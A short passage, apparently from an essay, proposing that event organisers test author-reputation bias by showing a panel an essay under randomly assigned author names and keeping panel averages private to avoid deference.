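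For an essay that makes a major argument, the organisers could do better by having a prominent author and a lesser-known co-author share it with the panel before publication. A random half would see only the prominent author's name, the rest would see only the co-author's, and everyone would answer within two days. After publication, the organisers could ask again and see whether people who had read the essay under the lesser-known name changed their answers when they learned who else had written it. That would combine the first two designs, using a real argument that the community was about to discuss anyway.

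The organisers should keep the panel's averages private until they have finished studying an event. If they published them sooner, members could start deferring to the panel.
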